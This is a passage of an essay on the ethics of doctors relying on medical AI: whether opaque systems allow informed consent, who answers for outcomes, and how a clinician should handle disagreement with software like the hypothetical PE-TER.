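Patients who agree to a treatment usually expect their doctor to know why she recommends it, but a doctor who follows an opaque system may not. Bjerring and Busch illustrate the problem with a patient called Mary, whose doctor relies on a network trained on millions of health records. The network is more accurate than any human expert, and it puts Mary's risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. It bases this figure on hundreds of variables whose connection with the disease no scientist can explain. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say only that Mary resembles people who became ill and that the system is usually right.

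In a second version, the network also ranks treatments. It gives removing both breasts a high chance of success, and chemotherapy and hormonal treatment low chances. Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects of each treatment, but not why hormonal treatment scores so badly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary cannot make an informed choice. They add that if her doctor expects her to distrust the system, he can either recommend the surgery and risk her refusing it, or recommend something he can explain but which is less likely to cure her.

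*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists what a doctor needs before she and a patient can share a decision. She must understand how the patient's condition makes a treatment necessary, trust the source of the evidence, including the reasoning behind it, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain all this clearly. Mary's doctor knows the side effects, but he can't understand how her condition makes the treatment necessary, and his only basis for trusting the evidence is the system's record.

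Funer (2022) argues in *The Deception of Certainty* that expertise enables a doctor to give advice, but she is entitled to give it because the patient could ask for her reasons and examine them. He recalls the Covid vaccinations of 2021, when people came to their doctors worried by reports of rare and sometimes fatal side effects. Some were satisfied with the probabilities, while others wanted to know where the figures came from and what they meant for someone like themselves. Funer accepts that many patients never ask for this much, but he thinks they trust doctors partly because doctors could answer if they did.

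Explanations may also improve treatment. A patient who understands a frightening diagnosis may find it harder to dismiss, and one who knows what an unpleasant drug is for may be more willing to keep taking it. DiMatteo and colleagues found in 1993 that patients were more likely to keep to their treatment if their doctors answered all their questions. This only weakly supports keeping the judgement with a clinician, because a doctor can answer most questions about a treatment without knowing why a program ranked it first.

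The main reply is that reliability can justify a decision without an explanation. Holm calls this the Validation View, though he doesn't hold it himself. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output if the system has passed the kind of tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Funer attributes the position to the philosopher Alex John London and to Durán and Jongsma. London argues that medicine is full of treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still give lithium to steady patients' moods without knowing why it works. If a patient takes lithium because trials have shown it works, few people would call that choice uninformed.

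Bjerring and Busch give two answers to London. First, a doctor who doesn't understand a blood test can usually find a specialist who does, but no one understands the network. Second, even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor knows who took part in the trials, how the researchers ran them and how large the effect was, so she can judge whether the results apply to her patient. The network, by contrast, may have relied on some mixture of education, distance to work, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would mean nothing to her.

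The second answer is more important, but developers can do something about it. They can publish whom they tested the network on and how well it did for women of Mary's age and background. Doctors know roughly this much about lithium, and the lithium trials don't explain why a particular patient should respond either. But Mary's doctor still wouldn't know which facts about her produced the network's result.

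Whether Mary needs to know the reason for a score depends on what she could do with it. Suppose the network gives hormonal treatment a low score because women like her tend to stop taking the tablets. If she knew that, she could say that she was determined to continue, and the score would no longer apply to her. If the reason is the type of tumour, she has nothing to add, and knowing it would not change her options. An explanation helps her decision most when she or her doctor has relevant information to add. In those cases it also makes the recommendation more accurate, for the same reason that it helps to know about Professor Glotz's broken leg.

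An explanation can also mislead. Some programs produce a heat map, which colours the parts of a lung image that most affected the output. Holm notes that the map shows where the system found something important but not what it found there, and that a clinician is likely to assume it was whatever she would have noticed herself. Critics add that a separate method produces such explanations afterwards, so they may not give the system's actual reasons. Holm replies that the ideal gas law also simplifies, yet helps people understand how gases behave. Language models can now give Mary a fluent answer to almost any question, but her doctor would still have to check whether the answer described how the system reached its result. If it didn't, it might lead Mary to trust a mistake.

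Holm concludes that reliability may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those the patient shares in. Funer also thinks accuracy is often sufficient, though he would require more transparency for some decisions, perhaps most. For the stroke patient, this seems to allow a radiologist to rely on well-tested software about whether there is blood on the scan. The treating physician should still be able to say why the benefits of t-PA outweigh its risks for this patient.

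### Who answers for the outcome

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 that the clinician's lasting role is accountability. They concede AI's ability in diagnosis, both on written cases and with electronic records, according to UVA Research News. They expect AI to keep improving and think doctors should welcome this. Their argument is about management, which is the choice of tests, treatment and follow-up.

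Parsons and Rodman argue that management has no single "correct" answer. Someone has to decide how much risk, and what kind, a patient should take. Sound advice may not work for a particular patient, because guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, and many patients have several illnesses at once, live in difficult circumstances, or want something other than what the trial measured. For example, a drug that requires weekly hospital visits may have the best trial results but be of little use to a man who can't leave his wife alone. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," Parsons and Rodman write, and they add that someone must answer for doing so.

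They describe the clinician's part as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They say she really owns this risk only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. Someone who knows she must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

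Part of this argument is Parsons and Rodman's prediction that having a stake leads to better decisions. A stake may do that, but it can also make a clinician defensive, like the radiologist who goes along with a flag for fear of a lawsuit. The prediction is also in tension with doctors' wish for a liability shield, which Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. However, a doctor who cannot be sued may still owe her patient an explanation.

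The rest of the argument is about accountability. A patient left disabled by a treatment may want to face the person who chose it and hear why. A program can produce reasons and an apology, but it has risked nothing and isn't the sort of thing that can owe the patient an answer. People who find this important will not change their minds merely because the program makes fewer mistakes.

Parsons and Rodman's line between diagnosis and management is open to challenge. Emanuel and his co-authors say that AI already handles treatment and chronic disease at least as well as physicians, and Medical Economics gives diabetes, osteoarthritis, high cholesterol and breast cancer as examples. To score such a comparison, researchers need a standard of good treatment, and Parsons and Rodman are concerned with patients whom the standard doesn't fit. But if there is no correct answer for these patients, it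 is also hard to show that clinicians depart from the guidelines wisely. Parsons and Rodman would need to follow up the patients for whom doctors made exceptions, much as Meehl proposed, and ask whether those patients did better or at least got what they wanted.

Even if somebody must answer for the harm, it need not be the clinician. Kiener's two conditions for answerability are having helped to cause the harm and having had an obligation to prevent it, and a hospital that chose the system can meet both. Patients can ask the hospital why it chose the system, how it tested it and what it did about earlier mistakes. The hospital can also replace the system, which a single doctor usually can't. The AMA has itself proposed a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical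 AI harms patients*.

Placing all the responsibility on clinicians may also be unfair to them. Medical Economics reports an argument by Christopher Myers of the Carey Business School and his co-authors that doctors are in a "no-win" position if they must rely on tools they may not fully understand and still bear full accountability. Myers compares this to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft while flying. He and his co-authors want health care organisations to support doctors with training and feedback instead of leaving the problem to individuals.

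A clinician who merely signs off a system's decisions is answerable only in name. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* observes that regulations often assume adding a person will combine the strengths of human and machine, without making clear what the person should do. A clinician who approves 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. If a family later asks why their father received a certain drug, she can say that the system recommended it and she saw no reason to object. The hospital could have told them that without her, and her signature may discourage them from questioning the people who chose the system.

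Parsons and Rodman can accept this, because they require the clinician to reason about the decision. Their argument therefore counts against many human-in-the-loop arrangements as well as autonomous AI. A hospital that took it seriously would have to give clinicians time to think about each patient. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* suggests that clinicians should be able to report problems with their tools and help change them, because they vouch for the tools they use, and that patients should help interpret the output instead of only consenting to what follows.

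An institution can take over a clinician's answerability more fully for diagnosis than for management, because some questions about management can't be answered unless somebody considered the individual patient. When software misses a bleed, the hospital can give a fairly complete answer by saying how often this happens and, if it is true, that radiologists would have missed more. But a man who can't leave his wife at home alone may ask why he got a drug that needs weekly visits, and the hospital can't answer him by citing the system's average performance.

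### A system that explains itself and asks

The argument from explanation would give no reason to prefer a clinician's judgement to that of a system that predicted outcomes more accurately, gave its true reasons, and asked patients what they wanted, including the follow-up question that Alice needed. Mary would learn why hormonal treatment scored badly, and could challenge the score if the reason didn't apply to her. The argument from values would also lose most of its force, because the patient's priorities would determine the ranking.

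Some of the judgement might remain with the clinician. Funer describes a "deliberative" relationship in which the doctor helps the patient see which values each option would serve, and may suggest that some of those values are more worthwhile than others. He takes this model from Emanuel and Emanuel, one of whom, Ezekiel Emanuel, now argues for autonomous AI. Patients might accept this kind of persuasion from a person who will face illness and death herself, but not from a machine. A single system could also push every patient in a hospital in the same direction, whereas doctors' influence varies because they hold different views about how to live and die.

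The argument from answerability holds up best as systems improve, because better predictions, honest explanations and good questions would not give a system anything to lose or make it able to owe anyone an answer. The argument supports having someone who has thought about this patient's treatment and will answer for it, while the hospital answers for the system. It doesn't justify keeping every judgement with a clinician. For example, it gives a radiologist no reason to overrule software that is better than she is at finding blood on a scan. The treating physician can also follow a recommendation and still make the decision her own, if she thinks it through and finds nothing that the system missed. She still answers to the patient for following it.

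## What to do when the clinician and the machine disagree

A physician who is accountable for a treatment still needs to know what to do when software recommends something she would not have chosen. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines this problem through a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had gut bleeding before. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in a minor branch of a lung artery.

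Doctors usually treat an embolism with anticoagulants such as heparin, which keep clots from growing or forming but make bleeding more likely. Without treatment, up to 30% of patients with an acute embolism die. However, small clots in small arteries may not always need treatment, especially if the patient bleeds easily. The evidence is mixed, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor.

A program called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would monitor the patient closely without giving any drug. Her hospital has used PE-TER for over five years, and it chooses treatments about as well as doctors do. The patient looks stable to her, has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and is worried about bleeding.

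### Deferring or overruling

If Parker defers, the patient gets the full dose. Deferring is quick, and Grote and Berens thought in 2020 that it could be reasonable, because developers have probably trained and tested such a system on several experts' opinions. But PE-TER performs only as well as the doctors, so the track-record argument gives Parker no reason to replace her judgement with PE-TER's. She has also seen and talked to the patient, and on Lange's total-evidence view, she should weigh what she has learned together with PE-TER's recommendation.

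Whether Parker has a good reason to depart from PE-TER's advice depends on what information PE-TER used. Pozzi and colleagues say in one place that it can adapt its advice to patients with a high risk of bleeding, and in another that it may rely mainly on the CT scan. If it used only the scan, the earlier bleed is a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense, and Parker has a good reason to depart from the advice. But if PE-TER took the bleed and the kidney disease into account, compared the patient with similar people, and still recommended the full dose, Parker would count the risk of bleeding twice by treating it as a further reason against the drug.

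If Parker overrules PE-TER, the patient gets monitoring and no drug. Laws and professional guidelines often require that she be able to do this, but Pozzi and colleagues object that these rules rarely specify when she should. Telling doctors to override "when necessary" leaves room for algorithm aversion. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after someone overrode a computerised safety system. They had to use an example from outside medicine because there are few documented cases of a clinician harming a patient by overruling a correct AI system.

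This is a fair complaint about the guidelines, but hardly anyone thinks that doctors should overrule a machine whenever they disagree with it. Parker could use the power the guidelines give her to choose something between her plan and PE-TER's.

Overriding a machine also gives the clinician more to justify. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the tool was right. Similarly, monitoring was one of several acceptable choices for Parker before PE-TER gave its advice, but now it's the one she has to defend. She might prescribe the drug simply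 because that is easier to explain.

### Calling in a second physician

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a "rule of disagreement". A physician may go ahead if an AI system confirms her diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts her. They wrote the rule for diagnosis, but it extends naturally to treatment. Under it, Parker would have to call a colleague.

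The argument for the rule has three premises:

1. A physician who disagrees with a second opinion has to justify her decision in a way that she wouldn't if the opinion agreed with hers.
2. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons, since either may persuade the other.
3. A physician can't exchange reasons with an opaque system.

Kempt and Nagel defend the third premise against the reply that researchers are making AI easier to interpret. They argue, as Holm does about heat maps, that a physician has to read her own assumptions into the AI's explanations. She also can't argue with the system, and if she adjusted its settings until the answer looked sensible, she would only be confirming what she already thought.

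Kempt and Nagel are also concerned about responsibility. They imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They think she may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The same applies to a machine's diagnosis, because a machine can never share responsibility as a living colleague can.

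The analogy doesn't quite support the rule. The physician could review the evidence again, conclude that her colleague was right, and take responsibility for the diagnosis herself. Losing someone to share that responsibility with is a reason for her to be careful, but it doesn't obviously require her to find someone else.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) attack the first premise. Two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Unless the physician knows why the other party agrees with her, she can't tell whether to feel reassured. So agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, and an opaque system can't provide the reasons in either case. If Jongsma and Sand are right, the rule should require a second physician every time Parker consults PE-TER, which would make diagnosis slower than it was before the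 hospital bought the software.

This objection seems right about the danger, but it treats the two situations too much alike. In the earlier example, the software is right in 92% of cases and the clinician in 85%. Suppose they are answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a clot, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then agree in 79.4% of cases, and about 98.5% of their shared answers are correct. When they disagree, the software is right only about two-thirds of the time. A hospital with few doctors to spare would do better to send the second physician to the disagreements.

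The calculation changes if the clinician and the software tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both are wrong together in 6% of cases. They then agree in 89% of cases, and 93% of their shared answers are correct, which is barely better than the software's 92% on its own. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* warns intensive care doctors that a clinician and a language model may both be reasoning from the same incomplete data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

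Doctors don't seem to allow for the possibility that they and the machine will make the same mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists treated the AI's predictions and their own information as statistically independent. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would trust a system if it confirmed their own view. A hospital that sends disagreements to a second physician could guard against false confirmation by also sending a random sample of the agreements. It could then estimate how often doctor and machine were wrong together without reviewing every case.

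The rule also works only if the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the machine's answer. Kempt and Nagel, in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, foresee that some doctors will look first and adapt their own diagnosis to fit. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. This might lead to worse decisions, however. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

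One of the two practical objections Pozzi and colleagues raise is delay, because treatment for an embolism works only if it is prompt. This is less persuasive than it sounds in Parker's case, because her own plan is to withhold the drug and watch. If that is safe, the patient can surely wait fifteen minutes for a colleague, and if it isn't, her plan already delays treatment dangerously. The objection is more serious at night in a small hospital where there is nobody to call. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule is for places with enough doctors, and that where there are none, getting some diagnosis matters more than distributing responsibility carefully.

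The other objection is that the second physician may not settle the disagreement. She might propose thrombolysis, a stronger treatment that dissolves clots, leaving Parker with three recommendations instead of two. If she sides with Parker, it may be because she has the same biases. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A second radiologist with the same habit would often back the first against the machine, and their agreement would partly be the same mistake made twice. The hospital could reduce this problem by letting the colleague examine the patient before she hears what Parker or PE-TER recommended, but this wouldn't remove biases that doctors acquire in training.

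It is also unclear when the rule applies to treatment. If the physician says there is a clot and the AI says there isn't, they plainly contradict each other, but it's less clear that they do when one recommends a full dose and the other a short course of the same drug. Kempt and Nagel say at one point that the AI's opinion must "deviate too far" from the physician's, which leaves somebody to decide how far that is.

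### Asking what kind of disagreement it is

Pozzi and colleagues think all these approaches go wrong by looking for an authority. In their view, Parker should first ask why she and PE-TER disagree. The disagreement may come from different evidence, different weightings of the same risks, or different aims. What she should do next depends on the reason, and some disagreements may not need resolving.

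Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, had already suggested sorting conflicts by their cause. One possible cause is plain error, which Parker should rule out first. Parker might discover in a minute that someone had entered the wrong kidney results. The paper describes three patients whom a doctor and a machine assess for breast cancer. In one case, the doctor has copied down the wrong history of earlier treatment. In another, the machine has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman who feels well. In the third, the machine finds early cancer and the doctor finds none, but the doctor can see how the machine might have reached its answer. The paper counts only this third case as a real disagreement.

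If there is no such error, simple arithmetic shows why the cause matters. The drug is worth giving if c is greater than w × b, where c is the amount by which it lowers the patient's chance of a dangerous clot, b is the amount by which it raises the chance of a major bleed, and w is how many times worse the bleed would be than the clot. Suppose, to use invented figures, that PE-TER's advice is based on c = 4 percentage points, b = 3 points and w = 1. Four is greater than three, so it recommends the drug.

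Parker could disagree with PE-TER about the facts. She may think that, with this patient's kidneys and history, the true figure for b is 6, which would make monitoring the better choice. To settle that, she needs evidence about similar patients, and PE-TER may well have more of it than she does. Or she could accept PE-TER's figures but think that a bleed would be twice as bad as a clot for this patient. Then w is 2 and w × b is again 6, so monitoring is again the better choice. Data about other patients couldn't show that she was wrong about this, so she would have to ask the patient.

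Disagreements about risk are harder to classify. Pozzi and colleagues ask how much weight a system should give to an old bleed, and point out that there may be no objective standard for how much risk is acceptable. Their question is partly about b and partly about w, so it helps to separate the two parts before answering. They also observe that Parker and PE-TER are both cautious, one about bleeding and the other about the clot. Advice to "play safe" would therefore not resolve their disagreement.

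Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether the doctor should tell the patient about the disagreement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* objects to making patients decide between rival authorities they can't assess. That is a good reason not to ask this patient whose estimate of b is correct, but Parker can still ask how bad a bleed would be, which the patient knows better than she or PE-TER does. She should also find out why the patient is worried about anticoagulants. Dread of another bleed is information about w, whereas a belief that the drug nearly always causes bleeding is a mistake about b that she can correct.

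Pozzi and colleagues give an example of productive disagreement. PE-TER's advice might prompt Parker to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. She would then be neither deferring to PE-TER nor overruling it. This may be a sensible decision, but not just because it is a compromise. A short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding for no benefit if the clot is harmless, and may not protect them for long enough if it is dangerous. Parker needs evidence that the short course suits patients like this one, as she would if nobody had suggested anything else.

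### A doctor with ten minutes

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for handling disagreements would be undesirable because the causes vary too much. Instead, they suggest that the clinician could reconsider, look for more evidence, repeat the diagnostic process, adjust the dose, put off treatment until the picture is clearer, or refer the patient to another specialist. Several of these would take longer than calling a colleague, so if delay is a reason against the rule of disagreement, it is also a reason against much of this list.

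Parker also has to act before the disagreement is resolved. She and PE-TER can go on differing about which treatment is best, and nobody may ever find out, but at the end of ten minutes the patient either gets the drug or doesn't. Pozzi and Jongsma say that disagreements about treatment will need careful handling to avoid harm. They ask how to tell these disagreements from harmless ones, but they don't answer the question.

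The right response may depend on how easily the doctor can change course. If Parker starts with monitoring, she may still be able to give the drug if the patient gets worse. She can therefore choose monitoring without being sure that PE-TER is wrong, as long as someone is actually watching the patient. If a wrong choice could kill the patient before anyone noticed, she has much more reason to settle the disagreement first.

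The proposal could also give her more guidance than the paper suggests. She could check what was entered, see whether PE-TER used the history of bleeding, ask the patient about bleeds and clots, then make her choice, record the reason and set a time to review it. With a stable patient who can talk, ten minutes might be enough. This is a kind of protocol, but it sets only the order of the steps, without deciding in advance whose judgement prevails.

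Better software would save her some of that time. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma recommend treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error, and want AI systems to display how uncertain they are and what information they lack. If PE-TER showed that the full dose came out only slightly ahead of monitoring, Parker would know she was departing from weak advice. It could also show that it had no information about the patient's own experience. Starke and colleagues add that a system that is almost certainly right should not display much uncertainty, because too much caution also misleads.

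### When one of them is better at the task

In the case, PE-TER and doctors perform comparably, which makes it easy to reject the idea that PE-TER is an authority. Suppose instead that the hospital's records showed fewer deaths and major bleeds among patients whose doctors followed PE-TER than among similar patients whose doctors didn't. If Parker disagreed with PE-TER, it would then be more likely that she was mistaken. Emanuel and his co-authors expect systems to reach this point in much of medicine.

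Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs, and that accuracy is a poor measure of a treatment recommendation. They make an exception for tools whose output can stand alone, such as software that detects diabetic eye disease in images. They address how common superior systems are, or were when they wrote, but not what a doctor should do when faced with one.

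In an October 2026 study, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of middle ear images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's 499 times. They accepted its answer in 395 of those cases, and their final diagnosis was correct in 96% of them. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, they were correct only 32% of the time. Across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. A clinician in this study who sought a compromise in each disagreement would probably have done worse than one who deferred to the AI.

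The figures also varied with experience. Professors who rejected the AI's answer were correct in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30, and junior residents in 8 of 48. Even the professors were wrong more often than right, but a rule on overriding the AI that suited the junior residents would have been too strict for the professors. All of them were assessing stored images, with no patient present who might mention a fact the system lacked.

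Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have proposed that whether a clinician defers to a system, scrutinises it or collaborates with it should depend on how well the clinician and the system each perform the task. A clinician would have most reason to defer where the system is clearly better, to scrutinise its output where it is worse, and to collaborate where the two are about equal or good at different things. This explains why the ear study and the embolism case can both seem convincing while supporting opposite conclusions.

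It also suggests dividing Parker's decision into parts. If software is better than she is at finding small clots on a CT scan, she should normally accept its finding of a clot. If PE-TER has data on thousands of patients with kidney disease, she might rely heavily on its estimate of the risk of bleeding, and adjust it only for information it didn't have. She is probably better placed to find out what the patient is afraid of, though the hospital should test that assumption too.

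Doctors and PE-TER are harder to compare on the choice of treatment as a whole. The hospital could follow up patients and count clots, bleeds and deaths, but doctors may overrule PE-TER mostly when patients are frail, and those patients would do worse whoever was right. The result would also depend on how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, and this patient may well rate a bleed as worse than the hospital does.

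## Whether stepping back fits the clinician's role

If Dr Parker accepts the software's reading of the scan and its estimate of the bleeding risk, she hands over work she spent years learning to do. Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, says AI programs are becoming "existentially threatening" for doctors because they threaten a doctor's identity and purpose. Kolata (2026) reports in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that Chen and many of his colleagues are asking when they should get out of the way. This feeling may explain why a doctor resists the software, but whether it gives anyone a moral reason to leave the judgement with her is a separate question. Kao, who edits the AMA's ethics journal, compares AI with the power loom and admits that it would be self-serving for him to argue that AI could never replace his fellow physicians.

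### Patients before pride

By the profession's own standards, a clinician's status matters little compared with a patient's health. The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, quoted in Consultant360, defined a profession as a way of life that uses expert knowledge "not primarily for personal gain but for the benefit of those who need" it. Arras (2001), in *A Method in Search of a Purpose*, explains that doctors must put patients' welfare before their own interests because patients are in the weaker position. Wartman and Densen (2024), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine the profession of medicine?*, list pride, prestige and power among the threats to professionalism. A radiologist who overrules better software because she dislikes being outperformed therefore breaks the standards on which her role is based.

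Clinicians already defer to test results and to colleagues. A doctor who receives a blood potassium result doesn't measure it again herself, though she may ask for a new sample if the figure makes no sense. A surgeon waits while a nurse counts the swabs, even if he is certain that none are left inside the patient. He defers to the count every time, including the many times his own judgement is right, and nobody thinks less of him for it.

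Lantos (2026) writes in *After the Aura* that people greeted the stethoscope, the X-ray and the MRI scanner each as the end of the physician, but that the role changed and survived each time. Diagnostic software differs from a stethoscope, however, because it interprets the findings for the doctor instead of giving her more to interpret.

### Referring a patient to a machine

Referral to a specialist is a closer comparison, because one person's judgement replaces another's. Suppose a general practitioner (GP) hears a heart murmur and decides that the question is beyond her. She chooses a cardiologist and sends him the patient's history. He examines the patient and recommends replacing a valve. If the GP has her own opinion about the valve, she will normally drop it. Knowing when to refer is part of her job, and a GP who insisted on managing every heart problem herself would be doing it badly.

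Bjerring and Busch used a similar comparison to argue for deferring to software, but the cardiologist offers more than accuracy. A regulator licenses him and can revoke his licence. He can give his reasons, and the GP can ring him to ask whether he knew about the patient's kidney disease. He also takes over the duty of care for the heart problem. A clinician who uses assistive AI receives a verdict but keeps that duty, as a GP would if the cardiologist sent back an unsigned note reading "replace the valve" and left the GP to answer for the operation.

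Institutions could fix some of this. Owens reports that in August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians. A hospital or manufacturer could also accept the duty of care for a class of results, as a laboratory does for its blood tests. Using autonomous AI would then resemble a referral more than using assistive AI does, because someone other than the clinician would have taken over the problem. It is harder to supply the reasons behind a result, although GPs can't always follow a specialist's reasoning either, and rely partly on being able to ask the specialist questions.

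In *High hopes for Deep Medicine?*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) argue that patients are used to doctors relying on other people but may find reliance on a machine disconcerting, especially for diagnosis. A patient who comes to see her doctor as the "handmaiden" of an AI may struggle to feel that the doctor is caring for her. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) similarly argues that when doctors defer to AI, patients have to shift their trust from the doctor to the system. This may become easier as patients get used to AI. Topol (2026) writes in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that patients already ask chatbots for first and second opinions.

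However, the analogy with referral leaves out Chen's worry. A radiologist who defers to a machine on scans gives up questions at the centre of her field, and no other doctor takes them over, whereas a GP who refers a heart patient keeps her own field and gives up only a question she never claimed to be able to answer.

John Pandolfino, a specialist in acid reflux at Northwestern University, is using AI to hand over parts of his own job. Kolata reports that his program GERDBot questions patients and sends those with milder symptoms to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. They get a call within a week, whereas patients used to wait up to six months. A second program will help less specialised doctors diagnose and treat the harder cases. Pandolfino expects that when the algorithm works better than a person, he will have to "find something different to do". If professionalism means putting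 patients first, he is behaving very professionally, though this is probably easier for an established specialist who licenses AI to a device company than for someone who has just qualified.

### Judgement as part of the healing

Some philosophers of medicine think that a doctor's judgement about a particular patient is part of the good she does, as well as a means to it. They draw on Alasdair MacIntyre's account of a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People can gain a practice's internal goods only by taking part and trying to meet those standards. External goods, such as money, status and power, are attached to a practice only by circumstance. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives the example of chess, whose internal goods include a certain tactical awareness and strategic imagination.

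Pellegrino applied this account to medicine. According to Ben-Moshe's *The Internal Morality of Medicine*, Pellegrino held that the end of medicine is "a right and good healing action for a particular patient". This end, together with medicine's standards of excellence, determines what doctors must do. Excellence in healing is an internal good, while making money is an external one. Knowledge and skills count as medicine only when someone uses them to heal, so technical skill alone doesn't make a good doctor. On this view, a doctor who carries out verdicts she can't assess contributes technique without judgement, and her practice is incomplete even if the patient recovers.

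Another worry concerns integrity. Ben-Moshe argues that if the values doctors serve come entirely from outside medicine, doctors risk becoming technicians with no grounds of their own for refusing a request. He imagines a competent patient who asks a surgeon to amputate a healthy leg because it has always felt alien to her. Many surgeons would want to say that surgeons don't do this, even if general morality permits it. Ben-Moshe is concerned about pressure from patients and society, but *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) extends Pellegrino's view to AI, calling for clinical judgement to come first and for a ban on forced automation.

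A clinician can lose her independence without anyone forcing her. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, mention an intensive care system that predicts when a patient's circulation will fail. Like Bjerring and Busch, they think a doctor should follow such a system unless she has solid grounds not to. At the bedside she often lacks the time or means to find any, so she depends on the system completely and has little room to think critically or take real responsibility.

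But a doctor can depend on a machine without losing her integrity. If she follows the alarm because she knows how researchers tested the system and which patients it suits, and believes that following it is best for them, she is acting on her own values. A doctor who believes a drug will harm the patient, but gives it because hospital policy forbids her to override the software, is acting against her values. The argument from integrity is a good reason to let clinicians refuse to carry out a verdict they believe is harmful themselves, but it gives the first doctor no reason to stop deferring. Pozzi and van den Hoven don't tell doctors to stop either. They want designers to build systems that let doctors act responsibly, and they want doctors to help ensure this.

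### The doctor's good and the patient's

MacIntyre's internal goods include both what a practice produces and the life of the person who practises it. *Missing the point?* explains that for a portrait painter, they include excellent portraits and "the good of a certain kind of life", the life of a painter. In medicine, the equivalents would be patients who get better and the life of a physician who heals by her own judgement. The two usually go together, but if software judges better than she does, deferring to it could help her patients while making her life as a physician less good.

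Medicine exists to help patients, not to give doctors fulfilling work. People still play chess although computers play it better, and this harms nobody because the point is to play. But a radiologist who insisted on the final say because she found the work fulfilling would harm her patients if software read the scans more accurately. If software missed 3 bleeds in every 1,000 scans and radiologists missed 8 (invented figures), leaving the decision with radiologists for this reason would mean five more missed bleeds per 1,000 scans, which those patients have not agreed to.

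Critics also doubt that doctors can work out medicine's purpose from medical practice alone. Robert Veatch, whose objections Ben-Moshe sets out, points out that an oncologist may want both to prolong life and to relieve suffering, so medicine may have no single end. Even if it has one, doctors may not be the best people to identify it. Arras gives the example of the duty to obtain informed consent, which came from law and political philosophy. In the early 1970s, many physicians complained that this duty had not grown out of medical practice. Arras thinks they were right, but that patients needed the duty anyway. Doctors who had sincerely believed that their role included deciding for patients had to change their idea of the role.

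Ben-Moshe's own view allows for such changes. He thinks doctors, other professionals and patients should construct medicine's norms together, starting from the broad aim of benefiting people who need care. If he is right, patients have a say in whether human judgement is part of the care they seek, and the answer may differ from one clinical question to another.

The Blog of the APA's *What is Clinical Medicine?* (2025), also by Ben-Moshe, retells the physician Quill's account of his patient Diane, who had leukaemia and declined treatment despite a 25% chance of survival. Quill had known her for several years and had seen her overcome alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind. After several meetings he became convinced that her decision was right for her. A program could have told Diane her chance of survival, but having a doctor who knew her, argued with her and let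 her persuade him was arguably part of her care. A stroke patient gains nothing comparable from having a person rather than a program find the blood on his scan.

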